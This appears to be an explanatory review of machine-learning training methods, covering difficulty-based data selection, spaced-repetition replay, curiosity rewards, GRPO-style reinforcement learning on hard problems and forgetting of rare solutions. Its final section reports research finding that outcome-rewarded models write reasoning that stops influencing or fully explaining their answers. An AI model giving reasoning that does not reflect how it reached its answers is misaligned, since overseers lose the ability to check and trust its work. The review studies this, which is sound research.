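The main weakness of hardest-first selection may be its lack of variety. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) fine-tuned two language models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, using five measures of difficulty to choose the training examples. Random selection often worked as well or better. To find out why, they sorted the training examples into clusters of similar items and checked how closely each selection matched the whole set. Random selections always matched best, and accuracy tended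 to fall as the match got worse (correlations between −0.71 and −0.90).

Pandia and colleagues then chose one example from each cluster, regardless of difficulty. This did about as well as random selection on the three question sets. On a much more varied collection, where a small random sample can miss whole kinds of task, it did better than every other method.

These results fit those of Toneva and colleagues, who removed only the easiest third of the pictures. A program that keeps only the hardest tenth may lose most of the ordinary cases. More elaborate selectors may still help. *DAiSy* (2026) reports that a selector that repeatedly re-estimates which text is useful beat random selection in pre-training at several model sizes.

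### Scheduled review of old text

During continued pre-training, replay protects a model's existing knowledge by including old text in each batch, but that text still has to be selected. Atreya and colleagues tested a method they call Spaced Repetition Training, which keeps a review record for each training example and uses the flashcard algorithm SuperMemo-2 to schedule its next review.

Flashcard users grade their own answers. In place of that grade, the program computes the model's perplexity on the example just before each update and converts it to a score from 0 to 5. A perplexity below 50 gets a 5, a perplexity of 5,000 or more gets a 0, and three thresholds in between separate the other scores. SuperMemo-2 then sets the next interval as it would for a flashcard, counted in training updates instead of days.

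The researchers trained TinyLlama on recent Wikipedia text under four conditions. One had no replay. The other three filled a fifth of each batch with older Wikipedia text and differed in how they chose both old and new examples: at random, by highest perplexity, or by the review schedule. Afterwards the model answered 500 multiple-choice questions about the old text and 500 about the new.

| | Old Wikipedia | New Wikipedia | Average |
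|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.3% | 13.1% | 33.7% |
| No replay | 11.7% | 17.0% | 14.4% |
| Random replay | 25.2% | 13.6% | 19.4% |
| Hardest-first replay | 27.4% | 38.8% | 33.1% |
| Scheduled replay | 49.0% | about 20% | 34.6% |

Scheduled replay preserved far more of the old material than the other methods, while hardest-first replay was by far the best at teaching new material. The two methods' average scores differ by 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error, and neither is clearly above the original model's. Based on these figures, a developer who cared mainly about new facts would choose hardest-first replay.

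Atreya and colleagues attribute the gap between 49.0% and 25.2% to scheduling, because random replay used the same share of old text. Training with scheduling was only 3.5% slower than with random replay.

### Did the schedule cause the difference?

The published settings gave the review schedule little chance to affect the results. Training made one pass through 31,729 new examples, with one old example for every four new ones. That allowed about 7,900 reviews for a separate set of 31,729 old examples, so at least three quarters of the old examples were never reviewed. The program marks all the old examples as due within the first few updates, then draws from those that are due. If it draws at random, most of its picks would be examples still waiting for a first review, so the schedule would behave almost like random replay. It is hard to see how this could produce a 24-point difference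 unless the program did something missing from the description.

The result is also very sensitive to the share of old text. In a separate test of scheduled replay, accuracy on old questions was 49.6% when old text made up 20% of each batch, but 23.6% at 5% and 23.4% at 35%. Atreya and colleagues attribute the drop at higher shares to the model having less room for new material. This could explain worse results on new questions, but not why more review of old text would halve accuracy on old questions.

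Another test, on computer code, used different values of the starting ease factor, which controls how fast intervals grow. When it was lowered from 2.5 to 1.5, average accuracy fell from 22.6% to 13.2%. But the ease factor affects an interval only from the third success in a row, and few examples can have come up that often. Such a large drop from a setting that affected so few examples suggests that a second run with identical settings might also give a very different score. The margins of error for the question tests come from resampling the questions, so they don't include differences between training runs.

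Another problem is that some scores were below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. The original model might have scored only 13.1% on new questions because the wrong options included outdated facts it had learned. But the model trained without replay scored well below 25% on both old and new questions, which a preference for old or new facts alone can't explain. It probably often failed to give a usable answer, or kept choosing a letter that was seldom correct.

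The whole drop from 54.3% to 11.7% could have happened because the model stopped giving answers in a usable format, with no loss of knowledge. If it still got 54.3% of its usable answers right, a score of 11.7% would mean that only about 22% of its answers were usable. That share would be about 47% if the usable answers were pure guesses. Scheduled replay might therefore mainly have preserved the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Researchers could check by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the text of each option, without asking it to write a letter.

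The same question arises for the larger model, Llama-3.2-3B, on broader tests.

| | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BBH) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.5% | 53.9% | 77.6% |
| No replay | 51.4% | 44.3% | 38.8% |
| Random replay | 50.0% | 8.4% | 6.8% |
| Scheduled replay | 57.8% | 52.6% | 76.7% |

Random replay damaged performance much more than no replay did on the reasoning and mathematics tests, but hardly any more on the general knowledge test. The reasoning and mathematics tests usually require the model to write an answer in a format that a program can read, while the knowledge test usually just compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options. The pattern would therefore appear if the model had stopped using the required answer format. It would also appear if one training run had gone wrong, since each condition was run only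 once.

On the Wikipedia questions, the larger model scored well above guessing under every condition, which makes those results easier to interpret. It got 43.0% of the old questions right without replay, 46.2% with random replay and 51.6% with scheduled replay. Scheduled replay beat random replay by about five points, not 24, and with 500 questions some of that could be chance. The researchers did not test hardest-first replay on this model.

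An outside test, TemporalWiki, supports part of their conclusion. It measures a model's perplexity on short statements of fact, so the result doesn't depend on the model choosing an answer letter. The larger model's perplexity rose from 2,112 to 6,209 without replay, but only to 2,785 with scheduled replay. Further training had therefore damaged more than the model's answer format, and scheduled replay prevented most of the damage. But neither this test nor the researchers' additional experiments on pictures and wines included random replay, so these results support replay in general and provide little evidence about the schedule.

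Other researchers can't rerun the original comparison exactly because the company hasn't published its questions, code or training logs. They could use public data to train several models under each condition and record which old examples were replayed and when. If scheduled replay still performed better, they could check the logs to see whether its selection of examples differed from that of random replay.

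### Real intervals and borrowed names

Several other methods are inspired by the spacing effect. In *FOREVER*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on up to 15 tasks in a row and saved 2% of each task's examples for replay. Their program replays saved examples from all earlier tasks together, at widening intervals, so it does not track which individual examples the model has forgotten.

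The program measures the intervals by how much the model has changed. It adds up the sizes of the parameter changes over the first 24 updates of a task, and that total is one "day". A later day may take more or fewer updates, depending on how fast the parameters are changing. In one test, this method averaged 42.5% across all the tasks, compared with 41.3% when the researchers counted updates instead.

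They also compared several schedules with the same total amount of replay.

| Replay on model "days" | Average score on all tasks |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 … | 42.5% |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 … | 42.3% |
| 1, 4, 9, 16 … | 41.5% |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 … | 40.9% |
| 15, 7, 4, 2, 1 | 37.2% |

This tests timing more directly than the experiment by Atreya and colleagues, and widening intervals performed best. But their advantage over equal intervals was at most 1.6 points, in one small model and one order of tasks, and the comparison includes no measure of variation between runs. The comparison with the shrinking schedule may also have been unfair. If the program used the listed days as written, it would have waited until day 15, when all the dates listed after it had already passed, and then replayed five times almost in succession.

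Besides timing the replays, the method applies a penalty during replay that keeps the parameters close to their values at the end of the previous task. Removing the penalty lowered the score from 42.5% to 39.9%, a bigger drop than switching to equal intervals did. *MSSR* (2026) describes another replay scheduler based on the forgetting curve and notes that few researchers have applied spaced repetition to replay in language models.

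Spaced knowledge distillation resembles the spacing effect less than its name suggests. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's outputs as well as the correct labels. Sometimes the two train side by side on the same batches. In *Right Time to Learn*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead first trained the teacher for one and a half epochs, froze it, and then trained the student on the batches the teacher had just seen. This raised one student model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 71.1% to 72.4%, and gains on other image datasets and models were mostly between one and three percentage points.

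The "interval" here is the teacher's lead over the student. The student still sees each picture once per epoch, as in ordinary training. The benefit more likely comes from the frozen teacher giving the student a stable target for a while than from the lead itself. When Sun and colleagues kept the teacher a constant distance ahead and let both models train continuously, the student did not improve significantly over ordinary side-by-side distillation.

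## Reinforcement learning on problems a model rarely solves

In the training experiments described so far, engineers supplied the examples and a program chose which ones to repeat. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so it can't return to a success until it has had one. On a hard task, it may never succeed by chance. One of the earliest methods for addressing this problem was an artificial form of curiosity.

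### Rewards for surprise

An agent is a program that chooses actions in an environment, such as a video game. If a game gives points only at the end of a long maze, an untrained agent wandering at random scores nothing, so it learns nothing. Engineers can add a reward for surprise. The agent predicts what it will see after each action, and the worse the prediction, the larger the reward. Familiar rooms become predictable and stop earning this reward, which pushes the agent towards new ones.

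Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents never received the games' own points during training, but one version still collected more points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. This was partly because the agents learned to stay alive, since dying sent them back to the start, which they could already predict.

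The reward fails when something remains unpredictable forever. If the maze contains a television showing random static, the agent can't learn to predict the next picture, so it earns more by watching than by exploring. Burda and colleagues demonstrated a version of this problem by putting a television in the maze and letting the agent control it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and the first proposed remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work. The remedy is to reward a fall in the prediction error instead of the error itself.

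Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, developed a new version of this reward for learning progress. It is the logarithm of the error expected before the latest update minus the logarithm of the error after it. If an update halves the agent's error about a corridor, from 0.8 to 0.4, the reward is ln 0.8 − ln 0.4 = 0.69. The error for the static stays at about 1.0, so the reward averages about zero, whereas a reward for error alone would favour the static. In noisy test environments, agents with the new reward explored more of a maze and scored higher on Atari games than agents with earlier curiosity rewards.

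Erdemli and colleagues proposed something similar for people, who become curious about a gap in their knowledge only if it seems manageable.

### Returning to promising places and surprising events

Curiosity rewards also fade as an agent explores an area, so it may stop going there before it has tried every exit. In 2019, Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced Go-Explore to deal with this. Their program keeps an archive of places, each a group of similar-looking screens, and the best route it has found to each. It picks a place, preferring those it has visited less, restores the saved game state there, and then tries random actions. If they lead somewhere new, it adds that place to the archive.

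Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which many earlier agents had scored nothing. This was almost four times the previous best. The routes it first found were fixed lists of moves that a small random delay could ruin, so the researchers then trained a neural network to follow the best routes despite random disturbances. Finding a solution and making it reliable were separate steps, as they are for a person who looks up why the sky is blue and later reviews the answer to remember it.

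In prioritized experience replay, an agent returns to past events instead of places. Many agents store their recent moves and the outcomes, then learn again from a random sample. In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues had agents favour events with larger errors, meaning the outcome had differed more from the agent's prediction. In one version, the chance of choosing an event is proportional to its error raised to the power 0.6, so an event with an error of 4 comes up 2.3 times as often as one with an error of 1. As the agent learns from an event, the error usually falls and the event comes up less often. Agents trained this way beat those with random replay in 41 of 49 Atari games. However, an event with a random outcome can keep producing large errors, much as a mislabelled picture does in hardest-first selection.

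### Rewards relative to a group

The most common method of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The program then computes the advantage of each attempt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

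Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure −0.38. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

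Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time. The chance that eight attempts include at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. If training visits the problem ten times, with eight attempts each time, the chance rises to about 55%. Returning to a problem can therefore help even if the model has not improved in between. If the success rate is zero, returning helps only if training on other problems has raised the rate in the meantime.

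Researchers can't confirm from failed attempts alone that a model's true success rate on a problem is zero. Some treat a problem as too hard for a model after 64 failures, but a model that solves it 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts.

### Replaying past successes

Standard RLVR discards each attempt after using it, so even a rare success counts only once. *RLEP* (2025) collects correct solutions from one training run and mixes them with fresh attempts in a second run. *EFRame* (2025) makes extra attempts at difficult problems and stores the rare successes for reuse.

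Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025) also asked which successes are worth repeating in *ExGRPO*. Their program fills half of each training batch with problems the model has solved before, leaving out those it now solves every time. For each of these problems, it replays the stored solution that the current model is least uncertain about.

They chose this rule because a right answer can come from faulty reasoning. When a larger model judged the reasoning behind right answers, solutions with sound reasoning tended to have lower uncertainty. Replaying the lucky solutions can spread their mistakes, which Zhan and colleagues call a snowball effect. In one case, models began to put invalid code into their answers to mathematics problems, and the researchers traced this to uncertain solutions in the store. Lucky solutions may still be better than none, however. Llama-3.1-8B solved so few problems that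 standard training collapsed, but replaying its early successes, including lucky ones, kept training stable.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that models learn the most from problems of medium difficulty. Their best evidence comes from training three models, each on problems from a different range of success rates. The model trained on the 25% to 75% range improved most.

Their test of the replay rule is less convincing. Average accuracy in mathematics was about 48% when the rule favoured problems with a 50% success rate and 46% when it favoured those with a 25% rate. But it was also 46% when the rule favoured medium difficulty more strongly. The original rule, as published, barely favours medium difficulty, since it chooses problems with a success rate of one in eight 93% as often as those with a rate of four in eight. About three quarters of the gap between the 50% and 25% settings comes from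 a single test with 30 problems, so much of the gap may be chance variation between training runs.

*DyJR* (2026) adds a small penalty if the model's probability of writing a recent correct solution drifts from what it was when the model wrote that solution. It uses this penalty instead of rewarding past successes again. The penalty discourages the model from abandoning one working method as soon as it finds another.

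The program keeps each solution for only eight training steps. Keeping solutions for up to 16, 32 or 64 steps lowered average accuracy from 34.1% to 32.9%, 31.7% and 30.9%, respectively, although each longer setting was run only once. These results don't necessarily contradict the spacing effect, because a person who returns to a question after a month has to produce the answer again, whereas the program trains the model on a solution that an earlier version of it wrote. The model may since have found a better one.

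### When every attempt fails

Replay can't help with a problem that the model has never solved. *Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) makes such problems easier without changing the answers. It uses problems that the model Qwen3-4B had failed in all 64 attempts. The model first gets each problem with four possible answers, then with ten, then with part of the answer filled in, such as "1__" for 101, and finally in its original form. It moves to the next version once at least half its attempts succeed.

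With four options, a model that guesses at random has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. Nearly every group therefore contains a success, but many of the successes are lucky guesses. Before training, the model's accuracy on the four-option versions was 33.8%. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, it knew only about 12% of them, and about two thirds of its successes were guesses. Sound reasoning still has an advantage on average, because it is rewarded every time.

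The later versions are harder to answer by guessing. In a preliminary experiment, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to one version at a time. Training on the four-option version led to 11.1% accuracy on the original problems, compared with 18.9% for the version with a partly hidden answer. People similarly learn more from recalling words than from recognising them.

After training on all the versions, Qwen3-4B solved 10.1% of the hard problems and Llama-3.2-3B solved 8.6%. Standard RLVR left Llama's score at zero but raised Qwen's from zero to 6.4%, so some of the problems were probably within Qwen's reach from the start. Chen and colleagues describe their other five tests as held out, but not this one, so memorised answers might account for some of the gain.

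Many of the problems were also faulty. Of the 8,922 that Qwen had failed every time, GPT-5.4 judged only 5,922 to be complete and answerable, and its answers matched the answer key on 958. Some of the others may have been too hard for GPT-5.4, but the collection included questions with missing figures and questions with wrong answers in the key. Chen and colleagues trained on the 958.

Another option is to reward each step. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) took solutions to 1,000 hard problems from a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, and divided them into steps. Given the steps so far, the model being trained reasons in its own words and then writes the next step. Its reward is twice the amount of text that matches R1's step, divided by the combined length of the two steps. If the model's step has 40 characters, R1's has 60, and 30 match, the reward is (2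 × 30)/(40 + 60) = 0.6.

A model can earn this reward without reaching the final answer. But the reward measures wording, so a correct step in a different style may score poorly, while a wrong plus or minus sign barely lowers the score. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs good expert solutions that divide cleanly into steps. Still, it worked much better than fine-tuning the model to reproduce the expert's full reasoning, which lowered its average accuracy from 24.6% to 16.6%.

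Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, gave the model temporary help instead. They put two worked examples before half of the problems at the start of training and gradually reduced this share to zero. In Q, a programming language that rarely appears in training data, the model then solved 26.3% of new problems without examples, compared with 5.0% after standard RLVR. With a different training algorithm, this help improved results on three kinds of puzzle but made them worse on two others.

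In Kapur's productive failure, a teacher builds the lesson on students' failed attempts. *LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's failed attempts in a loosely similar way. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, the program takes the first 80% of one attempt and converts each token into a list of numbers. It adjusts these numbers, without changing the model, to make the known answer more likely and the original ending less likely. The model then writes a new ending from the revised beginning. The program recovered at least one correct solution for about 40% of the problems that previously had none, and added these solutions to the training groups.

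Because the program works backwards from the answer, it could hide the answer in the revised beginning. Guo and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the numbers close to those of real words. Without this restriction, accuracy after training fell from 18.1% to 3.8%. But the program accepts any solution with the right final answer and does not check the reasoning.

The table compares average accuracy on a single attempt. Each row uses a different model and set of tests, so accuracies can only be compared within a row.

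| Source | What the model learns from | Original model | Standard RLVR | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Stored successes | 19.0% | 45.3% | 48.3% |
| *DyJR* | Recent successes as an anchor | 18.6% | 29.8% | 34.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | Easier versions of the problem | 35.9% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Deng and colleagues | Expert steps, then standard RLVR | 24.6% | 24.5% | 28.3% |
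| Guo and colleagues | Revised failures | 16.0% | 14.6% | 18.1% |

In the first two rows, the models could already solve many of the training problems, and standard RLVR produced most of the improvement. In the last three, researchers chose the training problems for their difficulty, and standard RLVR did not help on average. The new methods therefore seem most useful when a developer has run out of problems that the model can sometimes solve.

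Some of these gains have simpler explanations. About three quarters of Chen's improvement over the original model comes from the hard problems themselves and from GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, so practice with multiple choice may have helped. Guo's model reached 17.7% with standard RLVR when it made 16 attempts at each problem instead of eight. That is almost as good as revising failures, although training took 9.6 hours instead of 7.2. All the models in the table have eight billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones might respond differently.

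### Forgetting rare solutions

Most of these tests use new problems, and solving new problems is part of stable knowledge. But a model's average score can rise while it loses solutions that it used to find occasionally. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses by giving Qwen2.5-7B 256 attempts at each mathematics problem and counting the problems it solved at least once.

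| Training | Accuracy on a single attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| Standard, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| Standard, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| Standard, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

With groups of eight, standard training more than tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt, but reduced the share of problems it could solve at all.

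To see how this can happen, suppose a model solves a problem half the time, using a common method in 49% of attempts and a rare one in 1%. A group teaches the model something only if it contains both successes and failures. If the rare method doesn't appear in such a group, training rewards only the common method. The probabilities of all possible attempts must add up to 1, so the rare method tends to become rarer still. The chance that a group teaches the model something but misses the rare method is

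0.99ᴺ − 0.49ᴺ − 0.5ᴺ,

where *N* is the group size. This gives 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight and 72% for groups of 32. Small groups often teach nothing and so do less damage, while large groups are more likely to include the rare method.

F-GRPO makes updates smaller when the model already succeeds often. It usually multiplies the advantages by the square root of the group's failure rate, so a group with one success in eight keeps 94% of its weight, while one with seven successes keeps only 35%. This prevents most of the loss without extra computation. Differential smoothing, another method in the same comparison, preserved more (73.8%) but was slightly less accurate on a single attempt (37.7%).

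However, solving a problem once in 256 attempts is weak evidence of knowledge. Some of the problems come from AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right answer at least once in 256 attempts on about 23% of these problems. A trained model that answers more consistently makes fewer different guesses, so part of the drop may come from having fewer chances to guess correctly by luck.

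Plyusov and colleagues also measured how likely the models were to write specific correct solutions that the original model rarely wrote. With groups of eight, standard training reduced this likelihood more than F-GRPO did, which suggests that the model had lost more than lucky guesses. In mazes with only one correct route, standard training also reduced the share of mazes the model could solve given many attempts. Training can therefore make a model lose the ability to solve some problems, as well as alternative ways to solve others.

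### Right answers without sound reasoning

A model that keeps giving right answers may not be using the reasoning it writes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured its reasoning in two ways. First, they cut the reasoning off at different points and made the model answer at once. If the model is as likely to give its final answer near the beginning of the reasoning as at the end, the rest of the reasoning has little influence. Second, they removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, with and without the original question. If the other model's answers differ, the reasoning leaves out something important.

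During training, the influence of the reasoning fell in 19 of the 40 tasks, and its completeness fell in 17. In one task, the model had to rotate, flip and crop grids of numbers. Its accuracy improved, but it ended up writing only a vague plan instead of working through the steps.

Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. Its accuracy was about five percentage points higher than with reasoning on tasks where both measures had ended up low. It was 18 points lower on the other tasks, so reasoning seems to have helped with those.

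An answer can be reliable even if the model's written reasoning had no influence on it. The model may work out the answer before it writes anything, using a method that also works on new puzzles of the same kind. But readers can't use the explanation to check that method or predict which changes to the puzzle would make it fail. In Plato's terms, the model gives a true opinion without an account of why it is true.

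Two changes to the training helped. On eight tasks with especially poor reasoning, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples of a stronger model's reasoning, without the final answers. With 64 examples, the reasoning was complete enough in about 65% of cases by the end of RLVR, compared with less than 10% without the examples. The other change was to add one of the two measures to the reward for a correct answer. This generally improved both measures and left accuracy about the same, but did not reliably help on tasks the model could hardly solve at the start.
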